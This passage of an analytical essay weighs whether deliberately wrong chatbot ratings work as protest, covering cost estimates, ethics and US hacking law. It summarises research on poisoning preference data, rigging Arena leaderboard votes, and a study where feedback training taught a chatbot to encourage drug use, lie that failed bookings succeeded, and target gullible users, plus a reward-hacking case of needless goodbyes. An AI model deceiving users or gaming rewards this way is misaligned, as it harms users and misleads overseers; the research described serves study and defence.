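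The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs ratings, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

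OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the new version of the model felt slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that thumbs ratings can worsen a product that millions of people use, but much weaker evidence that a protest would work. OpenAI couldn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The voters were also presumably sincere, and gave flattering answers a thumbs-up because they liked them.

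Undirected wrong voting might have reduced the flattery. Suppose users prefer the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time. If 10% of the votes were wrong votes from people with the same tastes, the flattering answer would get 58% of the votes. Protesters who disliked flattery would have increased it by giving flattering answers a thumbs-up.

A model spoiled by wrong votes would also be easier to catch than a flattering one. The new reward signal and the A/B test both measured what users liked, so both favoured flattery. But if wrong votes had made the answers less useful, most users in an A/B test would have liked the new version less, and their ratings would have counted against releasing it.

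One part of OpenAI's explanation is more encouraging for protesters, because if adding a signal weakens the main one, ratings could do some harm even if wrong votes had turned them into noise. But the company could fix this by giving the ratings less weight, and it would lose little if they no longer contained any information.

After the episode, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously and to announce even subtle updates. It didn't promise to stop training on ratings, and still described user feedback as critical to its decisions. OpenAI didn't mention ratings in its 2026 summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so it's unclear whether it still trains on them.

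### Training on approval alone

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* shows more clearly what ratings alone can do, though the users were simulated. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters and some safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, the researchers used KTO to train the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones with the updated chatbot. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

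They designed the users to reward bad behaviour. In one setting, people described a harmful desire, such as returning to heroin, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was recommending drugs in the first setting and reporting failed bookings as successful in the second, though it had almost never done either before.

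In the setting where users had harmful desires, the researchers then made only some users easy to influence. The chatbot could see notes about each user's character, such as whether they were gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the smallest share reported, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful answers while behaving properly with the rest.

The small group had so much influence because the chatbot could tell its members from other users, so the majority's ratings didn't contradict theirs. This doesn't mean that 2% of users could ruin a chatbot for everyone. If a chatbot with a memory could recognise protesters, it might similarly learn to give the bad answers they reward mainly to them.

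The chatbot in these experiments also had no other reward signal to restrain it. Adding ordinary safety data to the training reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. When 2% of users were easy to influence, the chatbot scored no worse on tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before the training.

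Filtering worked somewhat better. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, regardless of the user's rating. A company could use a similar filter against wrong votes, since the filter needs no information about who voted. But the researchers' filter mostly removed blatant cases. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

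### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has tested models trained on user reactions in its Meta AI assistant. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted heart reactions. They then randomly assigned the assistant's users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
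|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model, trained on paid annotators' judgements. It fell because training harder for hearts leaves less room to improve anything else. Answers also became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. This fits the earlier inference that ratings affect a chatbot's tone more than its skill at tasks with checkable answers, although the drop in helpfulness shows that the harm can spread beyond tone.

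The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a superficial feature instead of the quality the score should measure. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version used the word about four times as often as the baseline, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing nonsense.

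Training can therefore exaggerate a modest pattern in the ratings, including one that people casting wrong votes created by accident. Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes by reading the model's answers, and the moderate version did not obviously overuse them. A company that read its model's answers could probably catch an equally conspicuous habit but might miss a subtler one.

The trial also shows how few reactions can decide an A/B test. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, so the moderate version's 9.7% gain was only about 97 extra hearts, yet it counted as statistically significant. One user who put a heart on 100 answers could have produced about the same difference.

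That user couldn't have chosen which version to help, because Meta assigned people to versions at random. Meta could have avoided the problem by counting people instead of hearts.

Han and colleagues also found that their reward model could help predict users' reactions before a trial. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that version had received from users, where 1 would be a perfect match. They suggest using such predictions, along with other checks, to block a release that users would like less. Wrong votes in the reward model's training data could therefore affect which models Meta releases.

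Before choosing hearts, the researchers checked whether reactions matched what people did later. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of thumbs-down in a user's first-day ratings, the odds that the person was still using Meta AI in the second week were about 7% lower. With more thumbs-up or hearts, the odds were higher. Some of Meta's ratings therefore seem to be honest. A company could use the same comparison to look for protesters, since somebody who rates nearly everything as bad but keeps coming back is unusual.

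Companies can also learn from users' behaviour without asking for a rating. Han and colleagues mention two examples, whether a user continues the conversation and whether they return the next day. A coding assistant can similarly record whether the programmer accepts or rejects suggested code. Faking this kind of feedback takes more effort than clicking the wrong thumb button. A programmer who accepts bad code has to remove it again, and a company that checks whether the code stays in the program would notice.

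### Votes on a public leaderboard

The closest real-world parallel to deliberately wrong ratings is false voting on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one before the site reveals the names. The site ranks the models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By October 2026 it had tens of millions of visitors a month and a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). It sells AI developers detailed analyses of their models, based on its users' feedback.

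A false vote on Arena directly changes only a ranking, but it could still influence training. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says the site shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models there, to help them improve those models.

Some people have a financial reason to cast false votes. Raab (2025) reported that trading on AI prediction markets had reached about $20 million in August 2025. DeFi Rate explains that two of the largest betting sites, Kalshi and Polymarket, will settle bets on the best AI model using Arena's text ranking as of 31 December 2026. An anonymous forum user claims to have made thousands of dollars by betting on the ranking and casting false votes to change it. Arena's operators replied that their defences filter out such votes. Neither side seems to have published enough evidence to resolve the dispute.

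*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many false votes it would take to change a model's ranking. The simulation used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes so that it wouldn't disturb the site's real ranking. The simulated attacker could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time, and voted for or against the model whenever it seemed to appear.

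| Change in the target model's rank | False votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed many more prompts than votes because the site chooses the models and seldom chose the target. The 557 votes that removed the top model from first place were a tiny fraction of all votes on the site, but equal to about 4% of the votes that model had received. Votes about other models did little to protect it, much as unrelated ratings do little to protect a chatbot against a planted falsehood.

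Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's ranking by voting in matchups that don't include it. Arena calculates all models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can slightly change the target's position. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 false votes, an attacker who also voted in these other matchups raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who voted only in matchups that included the target. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by only about one place.

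### Why rankings are easier to move than models

These numbers are small partly because the leading models are often nearly tied. If users prefer model A to model B in 51% of 10,000 comparisons, A leads by 5,100 votes to 4,900, and 201 extra people voting for B regardless of the answers would put B ahead. If instead 10% of the original votes had been undirected wrong votes, cast for the answer the voter thought was worse whichever model wrote it, A would still be expected to lead, by 5,080 to 4,920. The simulated attacks on Arena all targeted particular models, so they provide little evidence that undirected wrong voting would change the rankings.

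Two nearly tied models can swap places without anybody cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched past Arena votes for those with the most influence on the rankings. Removing two of them, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model in first place. The researchers chose those two votes with hindsight, and two votes cast at random would almost never have the same effect.

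A change of this kind is less important than it looks. If two models are almost equally popular, a company that picks the wrong one loses very little. When ratings are used for training, a few extra votes change a reward model's scores only slightly. But a headline about a new top model, or a bet on it, depends entirely on which model ranks first.

Huang and colleagues also found that rankings from the MT-bench test were much harder to overturn than Arena's, which they think is likely due to MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written questions. This suggests that the judgements a company buys from skilled workers may be more reliable than its users' ratings, even when no one is voting falsely.

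Careless voting may already be a larger problem on Arena than false voting. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are unreliable, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. But if its figure is even roughly right, Arena's votes are already very noisy.

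### Defences and reports of protest voting

Before the research on false voting appeared, Arena already blocked automated visitors, limited how often people could vote, looked for suspicious users and discarded votes in which an answer revealed the model's name. The researchers who ran the first simulation told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and helped it add more defences. By January 2025, the site was introducing logins and reCAPTCHA, a test designed to tell people from programs. These measures make it more expensive to create many accounts or cast many votes, but the researchers concluded that nobody could completely stop an attacker with enough money to hire real people.

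The researchers also tried to detect false voters by comparing each person's choices with those of ordinary users. This caught crude false voting but was much less reliable against votes that resembled normal ones. Detection improved when the site published slightly inaccurate scores, because attackers who relied on those scores revealed themselves, but honest visitors would also see a less accurate ranking.

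Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes against a strong favourite. With the filter at its strictest, their two most effective attacks still raised a test model six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at its loosest.

Arena publishes its ranking, so a false voter can see whether the votes are working. Companies that train chatbots on thumbs ratings have an advantage over Arena because they publish neither the totals nor their effect. A protester would have to guess whether a later change in the chatbot was related to the protest.

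Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor the paper by Han and colleagues reports any protest voting. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but their example is that people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

These statements are only weak evidence that protest voting is rare. A company can detect thousands of votes for one model or one false claim because the votes form a pattern, but a few people who click the wrong thumb icon on unrelated answers don't leave one.

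## What wrong votes cost a provider

Storing wrong votes costs a provider almost nothing. Generating answers for 100,000 dedicated protesters might cost a few million dollars a year, but that cost comes from their questions, not their votes. The votes could cost more, but only if they get into training. The provider might then have to clean or replace bad data, or run a model that has learned to write longer answers.

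### Storing votes and generating answers

If 100,000 protesters each ask for 50 extra answers a day and rate all of them, they cast 5 million votes a day. If the company keeps 10 kilobytes of text with each vote and pays two cents per gigabyte a month for storage, storing a full year of votes costs about $365 a month. Companies normally save chatbot conversations anyway, so the extra cost is lower than this.

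Generating the answers costs more. At an assumed $0.002 an answer, the protest costs the company $10,000 a day (10 cents per protester), or $3.65 million a year.

OpenAI's accounts allow a rough check on the $0.002 figure. Zitron (2026), who saw the audited documents, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company's cost of revenue, meaning what it costs to deliver a product, was $7.5 billion in 2025. Of this, $6.05 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing. At $0.002 each, $7.5 billion would pay for about 10 billion answers a day. If OpenAI gave 3 billion a day, the average cost would be about $0.007 per answer.

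Both figures are crude. The $7.5 billion also covers developers who build on OpenAI's models, and the company may count some of the computing for free users under another heading. Computing use also varies widely around the average, since a one-line reply takes far less than a task on which the model works for several minutes. The table therefore shows the cost of the same protest under several assumptions and compares it with revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI's approximate rate at the end of November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

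| Assumed cost per answer | Cost of the protest per year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0002 | $365,000 | 0.0007% |
| $0.002 | $3.65 million | 0.007% |
| $0.007 | $12.8 million | 0.03% |
| $0.02 | $36.5 million | 0.07% |
| $0.20 | $365 million | 0.7% |

If each answer costs $0.002, OpenAI earns enough in about 38 minutes to pay for a year of the protest. If the protest were spread over OpenAI and Anthropic, the cost would be an even smaller share of revenue. Benjamin Todd, writing in October 2026, put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July.

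At $0.002 an answer, about 2 million people would each have to ask 50 questions a day to add 1% to OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue. The protest would become expensive only if most answers cost many cents each, and a company can prevent that by limiting how often free users get the models that cost the most to run.

Casting wrong votes also takes protesters a lot of time. If asking a question and rating the answer takes 30 seconds, an hour of this costs the company 24 cents. A protester with a $20 monthly subscription pays the company about 67 cents a day, and would have to request more than 330 answers a day before the extra computing cancelled out the fee.

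Extra questions add to OpenAI's cost of serving users, but most of its losses come from elsewhere. More than half of the $34 billion it spent in 2025 went to research and development, and its revenue of $13.07 billion was well above its cost of revenue. Supporters of a boycott argue that the company is financially fragile. The historian Rutger Bregman wrote in early 2026 that it spends $3 for every $1 it earns, and Zitron's figures for 2025 put the amount at about $2.60.

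None of these costs depends on the vote. Someone who asked 50 questions a day and never rated an answer would cost the company the same 10 cents.

### Cleaning and replacing ratings

Wrong votes do have a cost of their own if they make the company's data less informative. The formula for how many votes a company needs also gives a way to measure the loss. If a dataset contains $h$ honest ratings and $w$ wrong votes, it is worth about as much as

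$$\frac{(h-w)^2}{h+w}$$

honest ratings. With 900,000 honest ratings and 100,000 wrong votes, the result is 640,000. The protest has destroyed the value of 260,000 honest ratings, or 2.6 for each wrong vote. When wrong votes are rare, the figure is close to 3. A wrong vote therefore does more harm than an abstention, because it cancels an honest vote and also adds noise.

The cost depends on the price of replacing the lost ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that a company pays $1 for a rating from an ordinary worker and $20 for one from a specialist, though real prices vary with the task. Replacing the 260,000 lost ratings would then cost $260,000 or $5.2 million. Each wrong vote would cost the company $2.60 or $52, compared with a fifth of a cent to generate the answer.

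That result almost certainly overstates the damage, because a company can replace a lost rating most cheaply with another free one. If 10% of votes are wrong, a company that used to collect enough ratings in 30 days needs 47. If it had been leaving more than a third of its ratings unused, it can use more of them and lose no time.

The damage also stops growing once the company has replaced all the ratings it trains on. No company would buy labels to replace all 1.8 billion wrong votes that the 100,000 protesters would cast in a year, which would cost $4.7 billion at $2.60 each. Han and colleagues' reward model at Meta used only about 100,000 examples with hearts. Paid labels for all of those would cost $100,000 at the lower price and $2 million at the higher one. The company might instead drop the ratings, which would cost no money but would lose whatever they were contributing.

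Each replacement label costs more on specialised subjects, where few users give ratings and only an expert can say which answer is better. But these subjects also need fewer labels. Buying 1,000 at $20 each costs $20,000.

Checking the data for wrong votes is also cheap if a model does it. If reading a conversation costs as much as writing an answer, a company can screen a million conversations for $2,000, and it only has to screen the ones it has selected for training. Human reviewers are far more expensive, but the number of conversations they read depends on how many reviewers the company employs, not on how many people vote. Suppose a review team costs $4 million a year and a tenth of the conversations it reads have wrong votes. The protest then wastes $400,000 worth of the team's time, but the company pays no more than before.

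The largest cost would come from a spoiled training run. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models. That is $29 million a day, so a protest that held up all of this work for one day would cost about eight times as much as a year of the worked example. This is an extreme case, because ratings affect only part of post-training and a bad batch would probably waste a much smaller run. The protesters would also have to make a model worse before they could cause this expense.

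### Making a model write more

A model that writes longer answers costs more to run every time anyone uses it, so votes that lengthen its answers could raise costs far beyond the conversations in which people cast them. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether false preference labels could make a model write longer answers.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and PPO, using a public dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs labelled for harmlessness. Their attack, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the labels. It started with pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, kept those whose answers a reward model scored similarly for quality, and reversed the ones with the largest difference in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), an increase of about 36%. The paper's figure of 73%, sometimes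 quoted as the increase in length, is the share of prompts that got a longer answer.

| Version | Average length in tokens | Increase | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed, chosen at random among pairs where the longer answer had lost | 74 | 16% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed by RankPoison | 86 | 36% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without its quality filter | 116 | 84% | 16.7% |
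| RankPoison, after the developer removes the 5% of examples that fit worst | 77 | 22% | 12.0% |

The longer answers weren't obviously worse. GPT-4 rated the two models' answers equally helpful on 71% of the test questions, and on the rest it rated the poisoned model's answers higher somewhat more often than the original's. An attack like this can raise costs without making the product less useful, so raising costs is a separate goal from spoiling the model.

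If OpenAI's whole cost of revenue rose in proportion to the length of its answers, a 36% increase in length would have cost about $2.7 billion in 2025, more than 700 times as much as the worked example. Even a 1% increase would have cost $75 million. But the 36% increase was measured on answers of only a few sentences. The attack added about 23 tokens, which would lengthen a 500-token answer by less than 5%. We can't tell from the experiment whether the percentage or the number of tokens is the better guide to the effect on a commercial chatbot.

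The provider would bear the cost of longer answers for free users and flat-fee subscribers. But Wang and colleagues point out that companies commonly charge by the token. Developers on such a plan would pay for the longer answers themselves, and the provider might earn more.

The researchers assumed an attacker who could see the entire dataset and choose which labels to reverse. People who rate chatbot answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can do neither, and a thumbs-down on one answer doesn't count as a vote for a longer one.

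The attack also needed a fairly large share of the labels, at least 3%. When the researchers reversed only 1%, it failed, and fewer than half of the model's answers were longer than before. Every label reversed in the random version in the table favoured the longer answer, so that version doesn't test undirected wrong voting either.

Undirected wrong votes could even save the company money. If protesters mostly vote against long answers because those look good, a model trained on their votes will write shorter answers, which cost less to generate.

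A company would also have good reasons to notice if its model's answers became longer. Length is easy to measure, and developers can penalise it in training. OpenAI has recently told its staff to pay more attention to computing costs. *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a December 2026 memo in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that the more efficiently OpenAI uses its computing power, the more of it can go towards earning revenue.

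### Does using a free account hurt the company?

Most of the predictable cost comes from use, so a protester might simply use a free account as much as possible. In February 2026, users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, disagreed about whether this hurts the company. The disagreement began in the comments on a post by NickLaing (2026), *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*.

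Andreas Jessen, who didn't pay for ChatGPT, asked whether he should stop using it. Leaving would save OpenAI some computing but might make investors less confident. NickLaing guessed that losing users would hurt OpenAI more than the saved computing would help, because AI companies were competing for investors. Ebenezer Dukakis suggested instead that someone who uses a free account and blocks the ads adds costs without adding revenue. Michael Dickens was unsure but leaned towards thinking that free accounts help OpenAI. They reduce its profit but raise its user numbers, and he thought that raising money mattered more than profit at the time. Dukakis replied that free users also lower the *conversion rate*, the share of users who pay, which could put investors off.

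By December 2026, 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 8.3%, were paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网. Another 100,000 free users would lower that conversion rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Lowering it to 8% would take 50 million. The 100,000 would also increase weekly users by less than 0.01%, so investors wouldn't notice them in either figure.

The argument still matters for individual protesters, whose net effect probably depends on how much they use the chatbot. Constantin reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors in that round would get 1.6% of the company, so every extra dollar of valuation would let OpenAI raise an extra 1.6 cents for the same stake. A protester who requests 50 answers a day costs $36.50 a year. To offset that in one funding round, they would have to add about $2,300 to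 the valuation, more than twice the average of about $1,040 per weekly user. Someone who requests three answers a day costs only $2.19 a year and would have to add about $137.

A light user could conceivably add that much, but a free user is surely worth much less to investors than the average user, because the average includes subscribers and partly reflects sales to businesses. The calculation also leaves out the more serious possibility Dickens raises, that impressive user numbers decide whether investors put in money.

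His argument has weakened since then. Brockman's memo made revenue OpenAI's most important measure as the company prepares to sell shares to the public in 2027, and described weekly users as a "proxy metric" that takes a second step to turn into revenue. But the memo is an instruction to staff and doesn't show what investors think. OpenAI also still plans to increase its number of users, according to Bloomberg's source.

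Advertising now offsets some of the cost of a free account, unless the user blocks the ads. OpenAI began showing ads to free users and subscribers to its cheaper "Go" plan in February 2026, at first as sponsored links below the conversation (Battelle, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, 2026). By the end of August, the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, the company added a larger, visual format (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

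So far the ads bring in about a dollar a year for each weekly user. At $0.002 an answer, that pays for 500 answers, which a protester would use up in ten days. But people who use the chatbot more probably also see more ads. If OpenAI gives 3 billion answers a day, its ads earn about $0.0009 per answer, a little less than half the assumed cost. Protesters who ignore the ads may bring in less, particularly where advertisers pay only for clicks. If advertising revenue per answer more than doubled while costs stayed the same, OpenAI would start to profit from an ordinary free user's extra questions.

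## Whether false feedback is justified as protest

Undirected wrong votes probably do little harm to a chatbot and cost its maker little money. The protest is harder to condemn because few people would suffer from it, but having so little effect also makes it harder to justify deceiving people and putting them at some risk. Most of the arguments for the protest come from writing about data poisoning in general, and several of them better support refusing to rate answers at all.

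### The case for spoiling unpaid work

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes rating, liking, clicking and posting as "data labor" that the public does for technology companies without pay. The companies keep the profits, while the public knows little about how they use the data and has hardly any say in it. But because the companies depend on this work, the public can pressure them by withholding it (a *data strike*), spoiling it (*data poisoning*) or giving it to a competitor (*conscious data contribution*).

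Poisoning can be as simple as using an ordinary feature dishonestly. In one of their examples, somebody who hates pop music leaves a pop playlist running in an empty room so that the service recommends pop to other people who hate it. A wrong vote on a chatbot's answer works the same way.

Three Monash University scholars of sociology, data science and criminology defended data poisoning in an April 2026 article in The Conversation, *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* They argue that it isn't simply an immoral cyber crime and can be an "ethically complex strategy to address social injustices". They think AI should benefit everyone and follow public values, and that history may show some poisoners were on the side of good. Thomson and Angus, two Australian media researchers, had earlier called poisoning an innovative answer to an intrusion on the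 moral rights of artists and users. Wilkowski, however, finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

One objection is that chatbot users do get something in return. Someone who asks ten questions a day on a free account uses about $7 of computing a year, if an answer costs $0.002, and the company could replace that person's few ratings with somebody else's for nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) would reply that the small size of each trade is the problem, because companies make billions of them, each too trivial to argue over, and end up with something very valuable. Their paper, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, proposes that people pool their data, including records of their chatbot use, and let an organisation they trust negotiate how companies may use it and what they pay.

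The comparison with workers therefore supports withholding ratings better than falsifying them. Strikers openly stop working, whereas a worker who stays on the job and secretly makes faulty goods hides the protest and leaves customers with the goods. A defender could answer that strikers usually have a union and some legal protection, while chatbot users have neither. That is true, but it mainly gives users a reason to organise, not to falsify ratings.

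### Harm to other users

A person who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects hasn't agreed to take part in a protest, and can't tell whether wrong votes have affected the answer. Vincent and Li's 2020 paper lists medical decision-making, accessibility tools and the blocking of hate speech as areas where poisoning could do serious harm. Health answers are also less well protected than answers to mathematics problems, because companies often have no automatic way to check health answers.

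One reply is that legitimate protests hurt bystanders too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* repeats the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than minor vandalism. But people know about an ambulance strike, so hospitals can prepare and patients can try to get help elsewhere, while nobody can prepare for a slightly worse chatbot answer because it looks like all the others.

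Protesters could also say that their votes are too few to hurt anyone. For a protest the size of r/poison, this is probably right for most subjects, but protesters who say this also concede that the model won't get noticeably worse. The protest can hurt the company without hurting its users only if the company catches the wrong votes and pays to remove them. The protest is most defensible in that case, though the screening would cost the company very little.

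It would help if protesters gave false feedback only on answers that aren't about health, but a reward model applies what it learns from one subject to others. If protesters always gave a thumbs-down to careful answers about cooking, the chatbot could learn to give less careful answers about medicines.

A different objection applies to people who oppose AI companies because they think AI is dangerous. Ratings probably affect a model's manners, helpfulness and refusals more than its ability to write code or do mathematics. A successful protest might therefore leave a model just as capable but worse behaved. Even *Mess AI* concedes that spoiled data could make an AI with good aims less likely.

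The best reply is that user approval isn't a very good guide to how a model should behave, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed. If wrong votes led companies to rely less on ratings, models might become more honest. They might also become less responsive to the public, since companies would presumably rely more on paid raters and AI judges whose instructions they write. Someone who objects to how little say users have should be uneasy about that.

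Other groups can use the same tactic. Vincent and Li warn that hate groups already exploit gaps in search results and could adopt other kinds of data leverage. Such groups can also use strikes and boycotts, but the public can see who is organising a boycott and decide whether to support it.

### Lying, secrecy and pressure

A deliberately false rating is a lie, although not every lie to a technology company is wrong. Many people enter a false birthday on a website that doesn't need the real one, and few would blame them. But that lie protects the person who tells it and works even if it affects nobody else, whereas false ratings can work as a protest through training only if they change the answers other people get.

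Secrecy also makes it hard to call the protest civil disobedience. The most widely accepted account, by the philosopher John Rawls, defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. Giving false feedback might not break any law, and it targets a company. The protesters also don't identify themselves or offer to accept a penalty. Rawls required openness because he saw civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and a secret act can't make that appeal.

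Many philosophers think Rawls's requirements are too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people may act covertly if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about US surveillance. People who deliberately give wrong feedback could do the same by later publishing their names and reasons. Other philosophers accept that secret acts are uncivil but think they may still be justified. Candice Delmas defends some uncivil disobedience in *A Duty to Resist*. *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (Bertram, 2018) contrasts her book with Rawls's assumption of a nearly just society.

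Edyvane and Kulenovic give the most relevant defence of secrecy in *Disruptive Disobedience*. They discuss activists such as Aaron Swartz, who secretly downloaded 4.8 million research articles from a paid library to make research free. They argue that some resistance aims to end a practice by making it unworkable and doesn't need to persuade anybody. In these cases, they think secrecy is legitimate if it makes the disruption more effective.

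But Edyvane and Kulenovic justify such disruption only against practices that shut people out of things they need to be full citizens, such as water, education or public spaces. The people affected may have the right to protest openly and still find that nobody listens. Edyvane and Kulenovic also reject the excuse that activists like Swartz had to hide for fear of punishment, since those activists could have called for a boycott or held a demonstration. Most chatbot users could do the same. Someone wrongly refused housing or medical care by an automated system would have a stronger claim, but rating a chatbot's good recipe as bad wouldn't reverse that decision.

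Secretly giving false feedback is a poor way to send a message, because the company can't distinguish it from ordinary complaints. If protesters instead want to disrupt training, they can justify the secrecy only if the false feedback works, and the evidence for that is weak.

They could solve the first problem by announcing the campaign. Vincent and Li imagine a group that poisons some data and then bargains over the "antidote". Bargaining requires an organisation that can make a demand and call off the voting once the company agrees, which a scattered crowd of anonymous users can't do. An announcement also gives the company a reason to check its ratings or stop using them. Vincent and Li point out that if the company finds and deletes the wrong votes, the poisoning becomes a data strike. Because nobody outside the company can count the votes, a well-publicised campaign might have the same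 effect on the company even if none of its supporters voted.

### What the law might say

The most likely legal consequence for a protester is losing their account. Terms of service often forbid users to interfere with a service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives Google's terms for developers as an example. A company could argue that deliberately wrong ratings break such a rule, and it could close the account without a court's permission. No chatbot company seems to have announced closing an account over ratings.

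Criminal law is much less certain. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has two relevant parts. The first forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in the case of a police sergeant who had looked up licence plates for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a bad motive isn't enough if the person was entitled to get the information. Chatbot users are entitled to read the answers they rate, so this part probably doesn't apply to them.

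In a footnote to the ruling, the Court declined to decide whether a contract can set the limits of access or only technical barriers such as passwords can. The digital-rights group EFF thinks companies can't easily create crimes through cleverly written terms of service.

The second part fits wrong voting better. It forbids knowingly sending information to a computer and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation, and it defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data". A prosecutor could say that protesters send false information precisely to impair the company's data. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote a court decision that counts "any diminution in the completeness or usability of the data" as damage, and wrong votes make a set of ratings less usable.

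The defence would argue that the company asked for the rating, stored it unchanged, and then chose to train on it. No court seems to have decided whether false ratings entered by hand count as damage. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) concluded that a poisoning attack "could plausibly" violate the Act if courts read its wording in certain ways, but *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) suggests that prosecutors might struggle to use the Act even if an attack on an AI system physically hurt bystanders.

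Automated votes would be riskier than clicking a thumb by hand, because a program that submitted thousands of ratings an hour would more closely resemble cases the courts have already dealt with. Prosecutors have used the damage provision against people who flood a system with traffic until it fails. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 case in which Pulte Homes, a housebuilder, sued a labour union over a mass of emails that disrupted its business.

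Ignoring a company's refusal might also matter. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity then declined to label its shopping assistant in a way that would let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued under the Act in November 2025. That dispute is about automated access, so it won't settle whether a person may give a false opinion through a button the company provides.

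Companies can sue under the Act too, but they normally have to show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* reports that a federal appeals court has widened what companies can count towards that amount. One person clicking by hand would rarely cause that much loss, though an organiser might. Campaigning openly makes the protest easier to defend morally, but it could make it harder to defend in court, because the organiser would have publicly stated an intention to do damage, which is one of the things the company has to prove.

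### The Stack Overflow protest

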